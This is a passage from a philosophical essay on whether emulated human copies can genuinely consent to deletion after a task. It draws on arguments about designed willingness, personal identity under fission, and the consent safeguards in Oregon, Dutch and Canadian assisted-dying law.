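It matters how common the willingness was before anyone selected for it. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 18*, one participant thought a low-wage economy would only need people willing to make copies that earned low wages. If a large share of people were willing, employers would hardly have to select at all. Likewise, if many lawyers would accept deletion, a firm that hires one of them gives us much less reason for suspicion.

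Competition can also produce willing workers without anyone choosing them. Shulman argues that lineages that accept deletion outbid the others for hardware. This origin doesn't show that the willingness is fake. Humans fear death partly because the fear helped their ancestors to reproduce, and we don't conclude from this that our wish to live isn't ours. The more serious worry is that the same competition ruins those who refuse, so some workers may agree only because they have seen this happen to others.

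Finally, the firm could shape a worker's values by training or by editing the emulation directly. Repeatedly choosing among copies can have the same result. A dog breeder who only picks which puppies to breed will, after enough generations, have a dog that loves to fetch. If a firm always makes its most compliant copy the next template, it will eventually shape the template's values even if nobody edits them.

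| Source of the willingness | What changes | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing whom to emulate | Who gets copied | The copies' agreement says little about how most people would see the terms |
| Competition among lineages | Who can afford hardware | Workers may agree because refusal would ruin them |
| Deliberate shaping | What the worker wants | The party that benefits from the agreement has produced it |

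### Volunteers who don't care about their copies

Another participant in the January 2015 discussion predicted that employers would always find people willing to be copied with minimal or no assurances about what would happen to the copy. The commenter thought the obvious candidates were egoists who don't identify with their copies, and that many such people probably exist already.

An egoist of this kind says yes at 9:00 because she expects the consequences to fall on somebody else. A firm that accepts the first volunteers will therefore tend to recruit the people who care least about who bears those consequences.

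But an egoist's copy is also an egoist. It wakes at 9:01 caring mainly about itself, and now it is the one the firm will delete. If another volunteer agrees because she thinks a copy's ending is like forgetting, her copy will think so too and may be content at 19:00. Both volunteers might sign the same form with equal sincerity, so a firm that relied on the form alone could not tell them apart. If the firm let copies refuse, the egoist's copies would probably soon do so.

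Asking the copy would not reveal whether it is a worker that stays cheerful even when its own life is at stake. Philosophers have mostly discussed such workers as beings designed from scratch.

### Sun Probe and the argument from self-respect

In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020) imagine a conscious spacecraft called Sun Probe. Its makers give it humanlike intelligence so it can revise scientific theories and adjust its sensors without waiting for instructions. From its first thought, it wants to plunge into the Sun on a three-day mission that will destroy it. It will feel intense pleasure as it dissolves and sends its last findings. It knows its makers gave it this desire, and it regards the plunge as a free expression of its deepest values.

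Schwitzgebel and Garza fear that people will be tempted to make willing servants, partly because a servant's cheerfulness makes it easy to believe that nothing is wrong. Their clearest example of a wrong comes from a comic novel by Douglas Adams, in which an intelligent cow presents itself to diners as the dish of the day and looks forward to being steak. The cow's capacities make it the diners' equal, yet it values its life less than one of their meals. Schwitzgebel and Garza think it fails to see its own worth, and they blame its makers for building it that way. They propose that anyone who creates an AI that merits as much moral consideration as a human should give it an appropriate sense of its own value.

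This argument depends on how trivial the purpose is. People who respect themselves sometimes die for others, and we may admire them when the cause is plausibly worth a life. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, says it is probably admirable for a soldier to die for comrades or for a child, but it would be a mistake for him to die to save the child's left hand or to spare a comrade a 5% risk of death. A being that gladly dies for something minor shows that it values itself too little. Schwitzgebel and Garza's extreme case is an AI with human capacities that destroys itself to test the temperature of a can of soda.

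Schwitzgebel argues that self-respect matters even for a happy being, because if it is good to recognize the worth of every other person, it would be odd to leave out yourself. If you saw a train full of passengers in a mirror and then noticed that one of them was you, you would hardly conclude that this passenger alone deserves no respect. He concedes that the argument probably won't persuade classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by pleasure and suffering, because a world full of delighted servants contains a lot of pleasure.

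Sun Probe is a harder case than the cow because its mission is valuable. A passionate human scientist might accept death for the same discoveries, especially if they would save lives later. Schwitzgebel and Garza are unsure about Sun Probe, and they suspect that the problem is "the wrong kind of history". They compare it with Second Probe, which starts with childish values, grows up with robot parents, goes to school and slowly becomes a solar scientist. By the time it dives into the Sun, it may be identical to Sun Probe in everything except its memories. But it has had years to consider other ways of living, so they think the choice is more fully its own. They say that Sun Probe's makers owed it a similar chance to explore its values and perhaps change them, though they don't say that it has no freedom at all.

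### Dying for a contract review

A routine contract review seems much closer to the can of soda than to the solar mission. Sun Probe can't collect its data without burning up, whereas Mara's copy sends in its notes before the firm deletes it. The client would get the review without the deletion, which only frees a processor. On the earlier invented figures for one-hour copies, each deletion gains the firm 48 minutes of peak work. If a person gladly died for that, Schwitzgebel and Garza would have good reason to say that she undervalued herself.

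Some task copies, such as the police copies and treaty inspectors, are more like Sun Probe, because deletion itself serves the job's purpose. The self-respect argument is weaker against these jobs, though someone would still have to show that nothing less drastic would work.

Mara's copy might reply that it values Mara's life highly but isn't giving it up, because it expects that life to continue and thinks it is losing only ten hours. This view of survival may be mistaken, but holding it doesn't necessarily show a lack of self-respect. Schwitzgebel's mirror suggests that the firm could check by asking the copy how it would feel about deleting a colleague's copy on the same terms. If the copy would be equally untroubled, it is at least consistent, but if it would be appalled on the colleague's behalf while cheerful about its own deletion, it is denying itself the respect it gives others.

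Mara's history is also much more like Second Probe's than Sun Probe's. She had a childhood, chose the law and could have changed her mind about many things. The copy has existed only since 9:01, so it benefits from this history only if Mara's past counts as its own. Even then, the firm could remove this advantage by editing her values shortly before copying her.

### Petersen's defence of designed willingness

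The philosopher Steve Petersen makes the best case for the other side. In *The ethics of robot servitude* (2007), he opposed the usual view that robot servants would simply be a new form of slavery, and defended even the controversial case of designing robots that want to serve. In *Designing People to Serve*, he imagines a Person-o-Matic, a machine that can make a person out of flesh or metal at the push of a button, with any inborn desires the operator likes. One such person might enjoy freshly folded laundry the way humans enjoy a good meal. Petersen asks what would be wrong with making her and letting her pursue her passion.

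One objection to relying on a copy's willingness is that somebody else chose what it wants. But nobody chooses their inborn desires; humans didn't choose to enjoy food, for example. Breeders gave Labrador retrievers the urge to fetch, yet the dog itself clearly wants to fetch and is better off when it can.

Petersen then asks us to imagine that natural selection produces people who like nothing more than making others happy. These people would be as free as we are, and it would not be wrong to give birth to one. The Person-o-Matic could build a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of such a person. If the evolved person is free and the duplicate isn't, only their origins could explain the difference, which Petersen finds hard to accept. He adds that a designed person could reflect on her desires and resist them, much as Gandhi could reason himself out of eating when he was hungry.

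One could try to extend Petersen's reasoning to task copies. Pacific salmon spawn once and die soon afterwards. If an intelligent species lived this way and its members welcomed their deaths, we would hesitate to say that they weren't really willing. By Petersen's reasoning, if a firm built a duplicate of one of them, the duplicate would be just as willing.

Petersen, however, defends servitude, not agreed death. His duplicates are also a better answer to the complaint about history than to the complaint about self-respect. Schwitzgebel thinks failing to recognize your own worth is a flaw whether the failure is innate or learned. An evolved person who would die to make a contract review cheaper would have this flaw too, although no designer would be to blame. To extend Petersen's argument to Mara's copy, someone would have to show that the copy's attitude to deletion is reasonable as well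 as free.

### Bales on being made as a tool

Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, accepts part of Petersen's case. He agrees that people can be autonomous, meaning self-governing in the right way, even though their desires have outside causes. He doubts that we would be less autonomous even if a god had designed us. He objects more narrowly to creating beings whose purpose is to serve their makers. He argues that creating such servants would impair their autonomy even if they were happy, never did wrong, could leave whenever they liked and had no earlier desires for anyone to overwrite.

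He borrows a case from the philosopher Alfred Mele to show that history can matter. Ann is a hard-working graduate student. Beth is less industrious, so the dean hypnotizes her until she is a psychological twin of Ann in the relevant respects. Ann seems autonomous and Beth no longer does, although their psychology is now much the same. This challenges Petersen's use of duplicates but doesn't refute him, because the dean overrode values that Beth already had. Petersen distinguishes brainwashing someone from creating a new person who never wanted anything else.

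Bales therefore also relies on the relation between a servant and its maker. He holds that autonomy depends partly on how other people treat you. If someone gives you desires because those desires are useful to him, he has marked you as subservient, whatever the desires are. A being that enjoyed the same tasks by accident would not have this complaint. Bales assumes that autonomy depends on a person's history and on her relations with others, and he acknowledges that philosophers dispute both assumptions.

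He separately objects to servants whose every wish comes from somebody else's wish, because they hardly govern themselves. That objection doesn't apply to Mara, who has her own friends and opinions and happens to have an unusual attitude to deletion.

The objection about origins applies to only some firms. If the firm merely chooses Mara, it creates the copy for its own use, but the copy's wants come from Mara, who already had them. If the firm edits out her fear of deletion, the copy's willingness exists because it serves the firm, and Bales's objection applies in full. It also applies after many rounds of training and selection, because by then the firm's needs explain what the template wants.

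Bales claims only that impaired autonomy is a reason against creating willing servants, and that other reasons might outweigh it. He also sets aside how we should treat such servants once they exist. This matters at 19:00, when the copy already exists. If the firm shaped the copy's values, ignoring its request could wrong it a second time, since it would have less say in its own life because of what the firm did. It would be better to give the copy time to reconsider before anyone acts on the request, and to stop making copies in this way.

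### Why Emma could not be willing from the start

Bradley and Saad ask whether OpenMind, the company in their story, could excuse its treatment of Emma by making her as willing as Sun Probe. They think the comparison fails because nobody can give Emma wholehearted values from the start. OpenMind has to train her to have them, partly by repeatedly causing her stress, anxiety or fear whenever she has an unwanted thought. It therefore has to do things to Emma before she approves of them, whereas Sun Probe was never unwilling.

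By the end, she holds her new values deeply, and they feel authentic to her. OpenMind has also given her a strong aversion to reflecting on them. If an interviewer asked whether she was content, she would sincerely say yes.

Bradley and Saad also reject the idea that OpenMind could rely on consent it has engineered. The engineering would itself require consent, and it happens before Emma's consent exists. Her agreement could hardly be informed, since the training involves deceiving her. Because her mind changes so much during training, agreement at one stage doesn't guarantee agreement at the next.

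Mara, as an emulation of a particular adult, resembles Emma in that she arrives with values the firm didn't write. Shaping those values would mean changing someone who already exists, so Petersen's defence of creating people who never had contrary desires doesn't cover it. But the firm could ask Mara first, and she might agree to lose her fear of deletion much as a nervous flyer takes a pill. That would solve the problem of who consents to the engineering if she were free to say no, but she may not be. The commenter who predicted indifferent volunteers also expected people in a low-wage economy to accept extensive changes to their minds if the alternative was starvation, perhaps in return for only a promise that nobody would leave them in abject pain.

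Bradley and Saad argue that the standard of evidence should rise when someone agrees to a serious harm that mainly benefits others. We demand much better evidence of informed consent from a person who offers a kidney to a stranger than from a patient who accepts routine treatment for herself. The copy loses more through deletion than the donor loses by giving a kidney, and the benefit goes to the firm. On their view, this justifies investigating where Mara's willingness came from, even though we rarely ask why a clerk likes filing.

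### How to tell authentic willingness from manufactured willingness

Because Emma is sincere, a firm can't prove much by showing that its workers mean what they say. It would do better to show that they had a chance to reflect, that they could really refuse and that some of them did.

Ten hours of reading a contract leaves little chance to reflect, so most of the thinking would have to happen before 9:00. Mara could think it over for a few weeks and talk to people who have turned down the same terms. The firm could ask her on several ordinary days, in case she would agree only in an unusual mood. It could also let a few early copies run past 19:01 and talk to her, so she could hear how the agreement looked to someone close to deletion. Emma's training fails this test because it makes her avoid the subject.

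Mara and the copy have a real option to refuse only if refusing would not harm them too much, and assisted dying laws include checks for outside pressure for similar reasons. Emma has no such option, because OpenMind adjusts her until she chooses as it wants. Even the freedom to leave may not be enough, since Bales's servants could leave at any time but never will. Schwitzgebel thinks a person should tend to reconsider the values that others have tried to give her. She may end up accepting those values, but he says this "cannot and should not be guaranteed in advance". He describes a contented cafeteria worker at his university, and says that a robot with a similar life and similar reasons would quit if conditions became bad.

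The firm could therefore ask the copy what would make it refuse. The copy might say it would want to continue if Mara had died, if the firm had mistreated it, or if someone had started it only to settle a bet. Its agreement then depends on the terms and is some evidence that they are acceptable, unlike the agreement of a copy that would agree to anything.

Actual refusals are harder to fake than answers to an interviewer, but when the firm counts them, it has to account for how similar the copies are. Suppose 3,000 copies finish their tasks and none refuses. If they were 3,000 independent people, a statistician could say with about 95% confidence that fewer than one in a thousand would refuse. But if they all came from one snapshot and faced similar tasks, the result is closer to a single answer from one person.

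One firm might ask a thousand lawyers, find a single volunteer and never see her copies refuse. A second might ask twenty, of whom twelve agree, and later see copies of three of the twelve refuse and carry on living. The second firm would have much better evidence that its other nine volunteers mean what they say. It would lose that evidence if it dropped the three and reported only on the nine, because a year later its records would show no refusals. An inspector would need to know how many people each firm asked, how many declined and what happened to the copies that refused. She should also check whether refusals become more common when the terms get worse, since a firm that can shape its workers' values could build in a small, steady rate of refusal for her to find.

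## Whether the original's agreement is also the copy's

Even if Mara agreed freely, she did so at 9:00, before the copy existed, and it is the copy that the firm deletes. The firm therefore has to show that her agreement also counts as the copy's.

### Same person or new person

The firm faces a dilemma:

1. Mara agreed at 9:00, and nobody has asked the copy anything since.
2. The copy either is the person who agreed or is somebody else.
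3. If it is the same person, the agreement is its own. But the person who gives a permission can normally take it back, so the right to withdraw is the copy's own too.
4. If it is a new person, Mara agreed on somebody else's behalf, and the copy has consented to nothing.
5. Either way, Mara's yes doesn't justify deleting a copy that says no.

Someone who thinks people can bind themselves irrevocably will reject the third step. But the firm can use this view to hold the copy to Mara's agreement only if the copy is the same person as Mara, because even people who think you can sell yourself into slavery don't think you can sell someone else.

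| At 19:00 the copy | If it is the person who agreed | If it is a new person |
|---|---|---|
| Says yes | It confirms its consent | It consents for the first time |
| Says nothing, because nobody asks | Its consent from 9:00 still stands | It has never consented |
| Says no | It withdraws its consent | It refuses, having never consented |

In practice, identity matters only in the middle row. If the firm asks the copy and abides by the answer, it doesn't need to know whether the copy is Mara.

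A defender could accept that the copy is a new person and point out that people sometimes consent for others. IEET's *Creating Ethical Beings Ethically*, an essay about testing software minds that can't consent beforehand, gives the example of parents who consent to experimental treatment for a newborn. It requires that whoever consents have the patient's best interests in mind and not be mainly concerned with the experiment's success. This might justify Mara in agreeing to the creation of the copy, since nobody can ask the copy beforehand and ten decent hours may be good for it. It doesn't justify her in agreeing to the deletion, because by 19:01 the copy can speak for itself and the deletion serves the firm.

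### Two people who both said yes

Lewis's view of overlapping persons seems to make the agreement the copy's too. If two people shared Mara's thoughts until the copying, the one whose life ends at 19:01 was there at 9:00 and said yes.

What that person agreed to is less clear. Lewis (1983) held in his *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"* that the two people can have only shared wishes before they divide, and the same presumably goes for consent. Suppose Mara thought, "The copy will be deleted and I'll carry on." That thought belonged equally to both people, and it was false of one of them. They could have agreed, as a pair, that the firm may delete one of them. If the firm's form refers to "my copy" as a third party, Mara has signed a different agreement.

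Lewis described a kind of survival insurance, taken from a novel by Justin Leiber, that could help the firm find out what Mara wants. A company records your mind from time to time, and if you die in an accident, it plays the latest recording into a fresh body. Lewis thought that anyone who'd be fairly satisfied with this mostly wants at least one branch to survive. If Mara would buy the policy, she may well be content with the firm's terms, although buying it wouldn't authorize anyone to cause the accident.

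The account also makes the number of people at 9:00 depend on what happens later. Simon Saunders, a philosopher of physics, calls this "reduplication" in *Time, Quantum Mechanics, and Probability* (1998). If a person divides in two and all the resulting people keep dividing, ten rounds of division require 1,024 people at the start. So if the firm starts another copy from Mara's snapshot three years from now, one more person will have agreed at 9:00. Agreement is not very strong evidence of consent if the firm can increase the number of people who agreed after the event.

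The dilemma still applies to Lewis's account, which makes the copy one of the people who agreed and so gives it the right to withdraw.

### If continuity carries the agreement

A follower of Parfit could say that identity matters no more for consent than for survival. When Mara books an operation on Monday, the surgeon may rely on her word on Tuesday because Tuesday's patient remembers the decision, understands it and still intends to go ahead. The copy has the same relation to Mara as she was at 9:00, so the authority of her agreement carries over to the copy, whether or not the copy is Mara.

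This is probably the best explanation of why Mara's agreement bears on the copy at all. But the surgeon would also have to stop if Tuesday's patient changed her mind, and the copy inherits the same power to withdraw consent.

The copy might inherit other things too. Saunders imagines a man who divides into two equal successors, under a rule that the first to wake is his legal heir. Both remember owning the house, and one of them loses it. The law may need such a rule, but the rule doesn't follow from continuity, because both men are continuous with the original. If the firm thinks continuity gives the copy Mara's consent but no share of her savings, it needs a further reason for treating the two differently. It could say that consent, unlike a bank balance, is partly a state of mind, and that the copy has that state of mind. On that view, what the copy thinks at 19:00 should count for more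 than what it remembers thinking at 9:00.

Continuity also limits what Mara can do once the copy is running. Mara as she is at noon isn't part of the copy's past. She is more like a sister who grew up with it, so she can neither confirm nor cancel the agreement on its behalf. If the copy has doubts at 18:00, the firm can't settle them by calling Mara.

### Asking the copy when it wakes

The firm could ask the copy at 9:01 whether it agrees, and the answer would be the copy's own on any theory of identity. A one-minute conversation takes 1/600 of the time for a ten-hour task, or 1/60 for a one-hour task.

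Even if the copy agrees at 9:01, its agreement will be ten hours old when the firm acts on it. Mara could have turned down the arrangement and gone back to work, but the copy can't choose not to have been made. Asking the copy gives it a real choice only if the firm has something to offer a copy that refuses.

The copy has the same mind that agreed a minute earlier, except that it now knows it is the copy. Whether Mara could have allowed for that when she agreed depends on what she should have expected.

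### What Mara should expect before copying

Philosophers of physics have argued about this question because of the Everett, or many-worlds, interpretation of quantum mechanics. On that interpretation, when a measurement has two possible outcomes, both happen, and the observer divides into two people who each see one of them. Physicists normally give each outcome a probability, so defenders of the interpretation have to explain what a probability could mean when every possible outcome happens.

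Saunders argues by elimination that someone about to divide should expect to become one successor or the other. She shouldn't expect oblivion, because she would survive if there were only one successor, and adding a second can't make that worse. Nor should she expect to be both at once, because the two don't share a mind. If the division is symmetrical, she has no reason to favour either successor, so she should treat them as equally likely. *Branching and Uncertainty* (Saunders and Wallace, 2008) defends a way of understanding talk about branching on which speakers can't say in advance which branch is theirs.

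On this view, Mara at 9:00 faces an even chance of finding herself the copy.

Greaves (2003), in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, denies that there is any such chance. In her example, Alice is about to divide into one person who sees "up" and another who sees "down". Greaves notes that the argument also applies to a divided brain. Both successors will be related to Alice as a person normally is to her earlier self, so Alice will see "up" and will also see "down", though never both together. Greaves argues that you can be uncertain only about a fact you don't know, and Alice knows all the facts. The question of which successor she will *really* become is a bad one, like asking for the exact location of an electron that has none. Alice should care about all her futures instead of betting on one.

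On this view, Mara at 9:00 can be certain that she will carry on and equally certain that the firm will delete her.

Many people in Mara's position would simply expect to carry on, because Mara stays on her own machine while the copy starts on another. Saunders's argument assumes a symmetrical division, so it doesn't strictly rule out this expectation. But the firm could instead move Mara to new hardware at 9:01 and start the copy on her old machine. If she thinks of such a move as routine, she can't also treat staying on the same machine as a guarantee that she will carry on.

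### What the copy finds out

Saunders says that after the division each successor "will have learnt something new". In *Belief update across fission*, Schwarz (2015) explains what kind of thing they learn. While Fred sleeps, a machine scans and destroys his body, then builds one successor on a moon called Monday and another on a moon called Tuesday. When the Monday successor wakes, he may know every fact about the universe, including that there is one successor on each moon, and still not know which of them he is. Schwarz calls the missing information "self-locating", and his argument doesn't depend on whether either successor is Fred.

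Mara likewise could have read the whole schedule at 9:00. The copy that wakes at 9:01 knows the same schedule and also knows that its own life ends at 19:01.

New knowledge doesn't always invalidate earlier consent. If a surgeon warns a patient of a one-in-a-hundred risk of paralysis and she is then paralysed, she still consented to the risk, because she was told about it. If Saunders is right, the firm has to tell Mara that she has an even chance of being the one it deletes. If Greaves is right, there is no risk to disclose, and the firm has to tell her that the deletion lies in her own future as much as the evening at home does. On either view, the firm can't tell her that nothing will happen to her. Someone who agreed on that assurance was thinking of the copy as another person, and the firm can hardly treat her agreement as the copy's.

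The copy could also answer during the short period before it learns that it is the one to be deleted. *Many Retrocausal Worlds* (2025) describes the physicist Lev Vaidman's position that a rational observer is not uncertain about the future before a division, but afterwards may be uncertain which branch she is in until she looks. The philosopher David Albert objected that this uncertainty comes "too late in the game" to explain what people should expect beforehand.

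The lateness helps with consent. At 9:01 the firm could put Mara and the copy in identical virtual offices and ask each whether it accepts deletion if it turns out to be the copy. The copy already exists, so its answer is its own, and Greaves agrees that uncertainty at this stage is genuine. If the copy accepts, the firm has a fair agreement from the right person, but it still doesn't know what the copy will think after learning that it is the copy.

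### Why the copy may refuse what Mara sensibly accepted

A small model shows how the two answers can differ. Let *g* be what the original gains from the finished task and *c* be how much the copy values staying alive. Let *a* be the weight the copy gives to the original's gain, from 0 if it doesn't care about her to 1 if it cares about her gain as much as its own. Assume the original loses the gain if the copy refuses, perhaps because the firm then spends her fee on the copy's hardware. Once the task is finished, the copy accepts deletion only if *a* × *g* is at least *c*.

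Take *g* = 10 and *c* = 8.

| Who decides | Value of deletion | Value of continuing | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mara at 9:00, with an even chance of being either | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 0.5 × 8 = 4 | Agrees |
| Copy at 19:00, *a* = 1 | 10 | 8 | Accepts |
| Copy at 19:00, *a* = 0.5 | 5 | 8 | Refuses |

If Mara follows Greaves and cares equally about both futures, she compares 10 with 8 and reaches the same decision, so her agreement is sensible on either view. The copy in the bottom row refuses, although it has the same facts, the same values of *g* and *c*, and the same character. Neither has made a mistake, because at 9:00 the gain was part of Mara's own future, and by 19:00 it belongs to someone other than the copy, though someone the copy likes a great deal.

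With these numbers, the copy accepts only if *a* is at least 0.8. A copy that thinks of deletion as forgetting a day might put *c* at 1, and then even *a* = 0.1 is enough. The result also depends on how much of the gain requires deletion. If the client pays as soon as the notes arrive, and deletion adds only 2 to Mara's gain by saving on hardware, a copy that cares about her as much as itself will refuse, because 2 is less than 8.

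Mara would prefer copies with a high *a*. Shulman observed that if A creates B and C and cares about them equally, A's wishes are best served when B and C care equally about each other. He thought that even someone who cared only about her own future selves would want to use psychological training to achieve this. Mara might therefore ask for the training herself. It would make refusals rarer, and because she would undergo it before being copied, the copy would remember choosing it. But if training raises a copy's *a* from 0.5 to 1, the copy accepts deletion because of the training, so the doubts about manufactured willingness apply here too, even though the firm didn't ask for the training.

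### Copies that can't resist

A firm might answer all this by pointing out that it has deleted thousands of copies and none of them resisted.

In *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, his review of *The Age of Em* for Reason, Ronald Bailey criticized Hanson's expectation that copies won't resist their endings. He saw "a huge potential source of conflict", since each copy would be a fully aware emulation with its own identity. He added that copies that wanted to rebel could do little to save themselves, because their originators would give them only the energy and computing time the task needed.

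If Bailey is right about the computing time, a record without objections is almost no evidence that the copies were willing. A copy that is horrified but has no spare minute and nobody to call ends as quietly as one that is content. Even if one objector in a hundred managed to get a message out, a firm could delete a hundred unwilling copies and expect to hear from only one. In the model, the copy with *a* = 0.5 refuses, but if nobody can receive its refusal, the firm's log will look the same as for the copy that accepts.

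Consent requires that the copy could have refused and knew it. This is hard to arrange if the copy runs much faster than its human supervisor. At a thousand times human speed, the minute she takes to read its objection lasts nearly 17 hours for the copy, which would be deleted long before she finished. The objection would have to go to someone who runs as fast as the copy does, or trigger an automatic pause that lasts until a person has read it.

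Hanson could reply that his copies don't resist because they don't mind, and he may be right about many of them. An employer could find out by giving them the extra minute. If it is confident that its copies are content, it has little to lose by this, so reluctance would be some reason for suspicion.

### One agreement for ten thousand copies

If most emulations are temporary copies, as Hanson expects, a firm would probably rely on one agreement, saved in a snapshot, for ten thousand copies over several years.

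How much this changes what Mara should expect depends on how one counts. In *Back to the Future*, an essay on whether copying could rescue people from suffering, Turchin makes the chance of being a certain kind of copy proportional to that kind's share of all the copies. If someone makes a hundred copies of you and puts 99 of them in red boxes, you should be 99% confident that your box is red. By that rule, Mara has one chance in 10,001 of being the one who carries on. Turchin acknowledges that other ways of reasoning may give different results. Saunders works out the chances one division at a time, because nobody can know in advance how many further divisions each successor will go through. If extended to snapshots, his rule might give Mara an even chance of carrying on, with the other half spread over all the copies.

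Whether she should agree could depend on this difference. Suppose the fees can do her only so much good, so that ten thousand finished tasks are worth 1,000 to her instead of 100,000, while each copy still values its own life at 8.

| How Mara counts | Value of deletion | Value of letting copies continue | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the number of copies | 1,000 ÷ 10,001 = 0.1 | Almost 8 | Refuses |
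| One division at a time | 0.5 × 1,000 = 500 | 0.5 × 8 = 4 | Agrees |

If Mara cares about every future equally, Greaves's advice to care about all of them favours refusal, because she would be comparing 1,000 with 80,000. A firm that promised to inform her fully would have to admit that experts disagree about a number her decision may depend on. It should at least tell her how many copies it plans to start, though it may not know.

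The original may not know the tasks either. Mara agreed with a supply contract in mind. A copy that wakes to find that its job is to look through photographs of a massacre will remember agreeing to be deleted, but not agreeing to do that work. Deletion can also be acceptable on average without being acceptable to every copy. Suppose half of the ten thousand tasks are worth 18 each to Mara and half are worth 2. The average is 10, which was enough to make deletion acceptable when *c* was 8 and *a* was 1. But the 5,000 copies with the smaller tasks would each be giving up 8 for a task worth 2, and even the most devoted of them would refuse.

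Mara could limit the agreement to contract work, ten hours per copy, five hundred copies and one year, after which the firm would have to ask her again. She could also cancel it for copies the firm hasn't started yet, because the snapshot records her mind and, until a copy wakes, hers is the only permission the firm could rely on. A copy that wakes two years later might not know that she had cancelled or how much time had passed, so the firm would have to tell it.

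Limits of this kind make the agreement a better guide to what each copy would accept, and so would testing every new kind of task on a single copy first. The agreement would still only be a prediction, and the firm can avoid relying on it by asking each copy directly. Asking ten thousand copies for a minute each would take about 167 of their 100,000 working hours.

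## What assisted dying laws require, and how a task copy compares

Assisted dying laws contain some of the most detailed rules for accepting a person's agreement to her own death, and Oregon has nearly thirty years of case records showing how its rules work. Legislators wrote these laws for sick people, so some of the conditions concern illness, and a healthy copy can't be expected to meet those. The other conditions are meant to ensure that the person means what she says, which a firm relying on a copy's consent also has to establish.

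### What a patient must do in Oregon

Under *Oregon's Death with Dignity Act*, an adult may ask a doctor for a lethal prescription if she is capable of making health care decisions and has an incurable disease that will probably kill her within six months. Age or disability alone doesn't qualify anyone. A second doctor has to confirm the diagnosis. The first doctor must explain the diagnosis, the prognosis, the risks and likely result of the drugs, and the feasible alternatives, such as hospice care and pain control. If either doctor suspects that depression or another disorder is impairing the patient's judgement, a psychiatrist or psychologist has to rule this out.

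The patient must make an oral request, a written request, and a second oral request at least fifteen days after the first. At least 48 hours must also pass between the written request and the prescription. Two witnesses must attest that she is capable and that nobody is coercing her. At least one witness must not be her relative, her heir, or an owner or employee of the facility treating her. Since 2020, a patient has been exempt from a waiting period if the doctor expects her to die before it ends.

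She then takes the drugs herself, because the Act doesn't authorize anyone to give a lethal injection. She needs sound judgement to request the drugs, but she can withdraw her request at any time, in any way and in any state of mind.

Oregon also invalidates any contract term that would affect whether a patient may make or withdraw a request for assisted dying, and it bars insurers from making her premium depend on such a request. Pressuring a patient into making a request is a serious felony, and so is hiding her withdrawal of one in order to cause her death.

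If these provisions covered emulations, they would void any clause that made Mara's agreement binding. They would very probably also void the milder arrangement, in which the copy may refuse deletion but Mara has to pay if it does, since a penalty for withdrawing affects whether someone withdraws. The insurance rule suggests a similar ban on lenders offering cheaper hardware loans to emulations that accept deletion.

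### Dutch and Canadian requirements

In the Netherlands, ending a life on request is a crime unless a doctor does it, follows six statutory rules of due care and reports the case. Regional review committees, known by the Dutch initials RTE, examine every report. As the RTE's *EuthanasiaCode* explains, the doctor must be satisfied that the request is voluntary and well considered, and that the patient's suffering is unbearable with no prospect of improvement. The doctor must also fully inform the patient, agree with the patient that there is no reasonable alternative, get a written opinion from an independent doctor who has seen the patient, and end the patient's life with proper medical care.

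The patient must make the request herself, not through her parents or legal representatives, and she doesn't need her family's approval. A request may be involuntary because somebody pressured her or because it comes from a disorder that affects her capacity to decide. Doctors can judge fairly objectively whether her condition might improve. Whether her suffering is unbearable depends on her own history and stamina, but the doctor must still be able to see from her point of view that it is, and convince the committee.

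Dutch law has no equivalent of Oregon's six-month limit. Life expectancy is not a criterion, according to guidance reproduced in BioEdge (2026), so a doctor may grant a request from someone who might otherwise live for many years.

Under Canada's Criminal Code, a patient seeking assisted dying must have a serious and incurable illness, disease or disability, an advanced and irreversible decline, and lasting suffering that she finds intolerable. Two independent practitioners assess her. If her natural death is reasonably foreseeable, she follows track 1, which has had no minimum wait since 2021. Otherwise she follows track 2, where the assessment normally takes at least 90 days and the practitioners must also agree that she has seriously considered other ways to relieve her suffering. The Government of Canada's *Medical assistance in dying* gives 17 March 2027 as the earliest date on which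 mental illness alone could make someone eligible.

| | Oregon | Netherlands | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical condition | Death expected within six months | Unbearable suffering with no prospect of improvement | Incurable condition, advanced decline and intolerable suffering |
| Alternatives | The doctor explains them | Doctor and patient agree that none is reasonable | The practitioner explains them; on track 2 the patient must seriously consider them |
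| Minimum wait | 15 days, unless she would die sooner | None | None on track 1, normally 90 days on track 2 |
| Who ends the life | The patient | Nearly always the doctor | Nearly always a doctor or nurse practitioner |

### Recent laws and the latest numbers

England and Wales came close to legalising assisted dying. In June 2025 the House of Commons passed a bill for adults with less than six months to live, subject to approval by two doctors and an expert panel. The Straits Times' *UK lawmakers throw out Bill to legalise assisted dying* reports that more than 1,200 amendments then stalled it in the House of Lords. A member of the Commons reintroduced the bill, but the Commons rejected it by 286 votes to 270 on 11 September 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.K. lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying* (2026). Opponents argued that it would expose vulnerable people to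 pressure. Helping someone to die remains a crime in England and Wales. Scotland's parliament also rejected a bill in 2026, while Jersey and the Isle of Man have passed laws that await royal assent.

President Macron promulgated France's assisted dying law in August 2026, but nobody can use it until the government issues the necessary decrees. *France promulgates law creating right to assisted dying* (Tastan Sevinc, 2026) reports that the patient must have a serious and incurable illness at an advanced or terminal stage, and must be able to make an informed decision until the final moment. She must take the substance herself unless she is physically unable to. Mejor Informado's *Francia legaliza la ayuda a morir* adds that the doctor has fifteen days to answer her request, and that she must then wait at least two days before confirming it. The two accounts differ on whether the suffering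 has to be physical. Uruguay passed an assisted dying law in 2025.

The Dutch committees received 10,341 reports in 2025, according to their annual report, the RTE's *Jaarverslag 2025*. That is 3.8% more than in 2024 and nearly 6% of all deaths in the country. In Canada, 16,499 people had an assisted death in 2024, about 5% of all deaths. These figures come from Health Canada's *Sixth Annual Report on Medical Assistance in Dying in Canada* (2025), as covered in the Lethbridge Herald's *Most assisted deaths in Canada come after cancer diagnosis* (2025). Of these people, 4.4%, a little over 700, were on track 2. In Oregon, 400 people had an assisted death in 2025, about 1% of all deaths.

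The Dutch committees found doctors had broken the rules in only seven of the cases they judged in 2025. The low number may mean doctors are very careful, but a committee relies heavily on what the doctors report and gives its verdict after the patient has died.

### How many people stop

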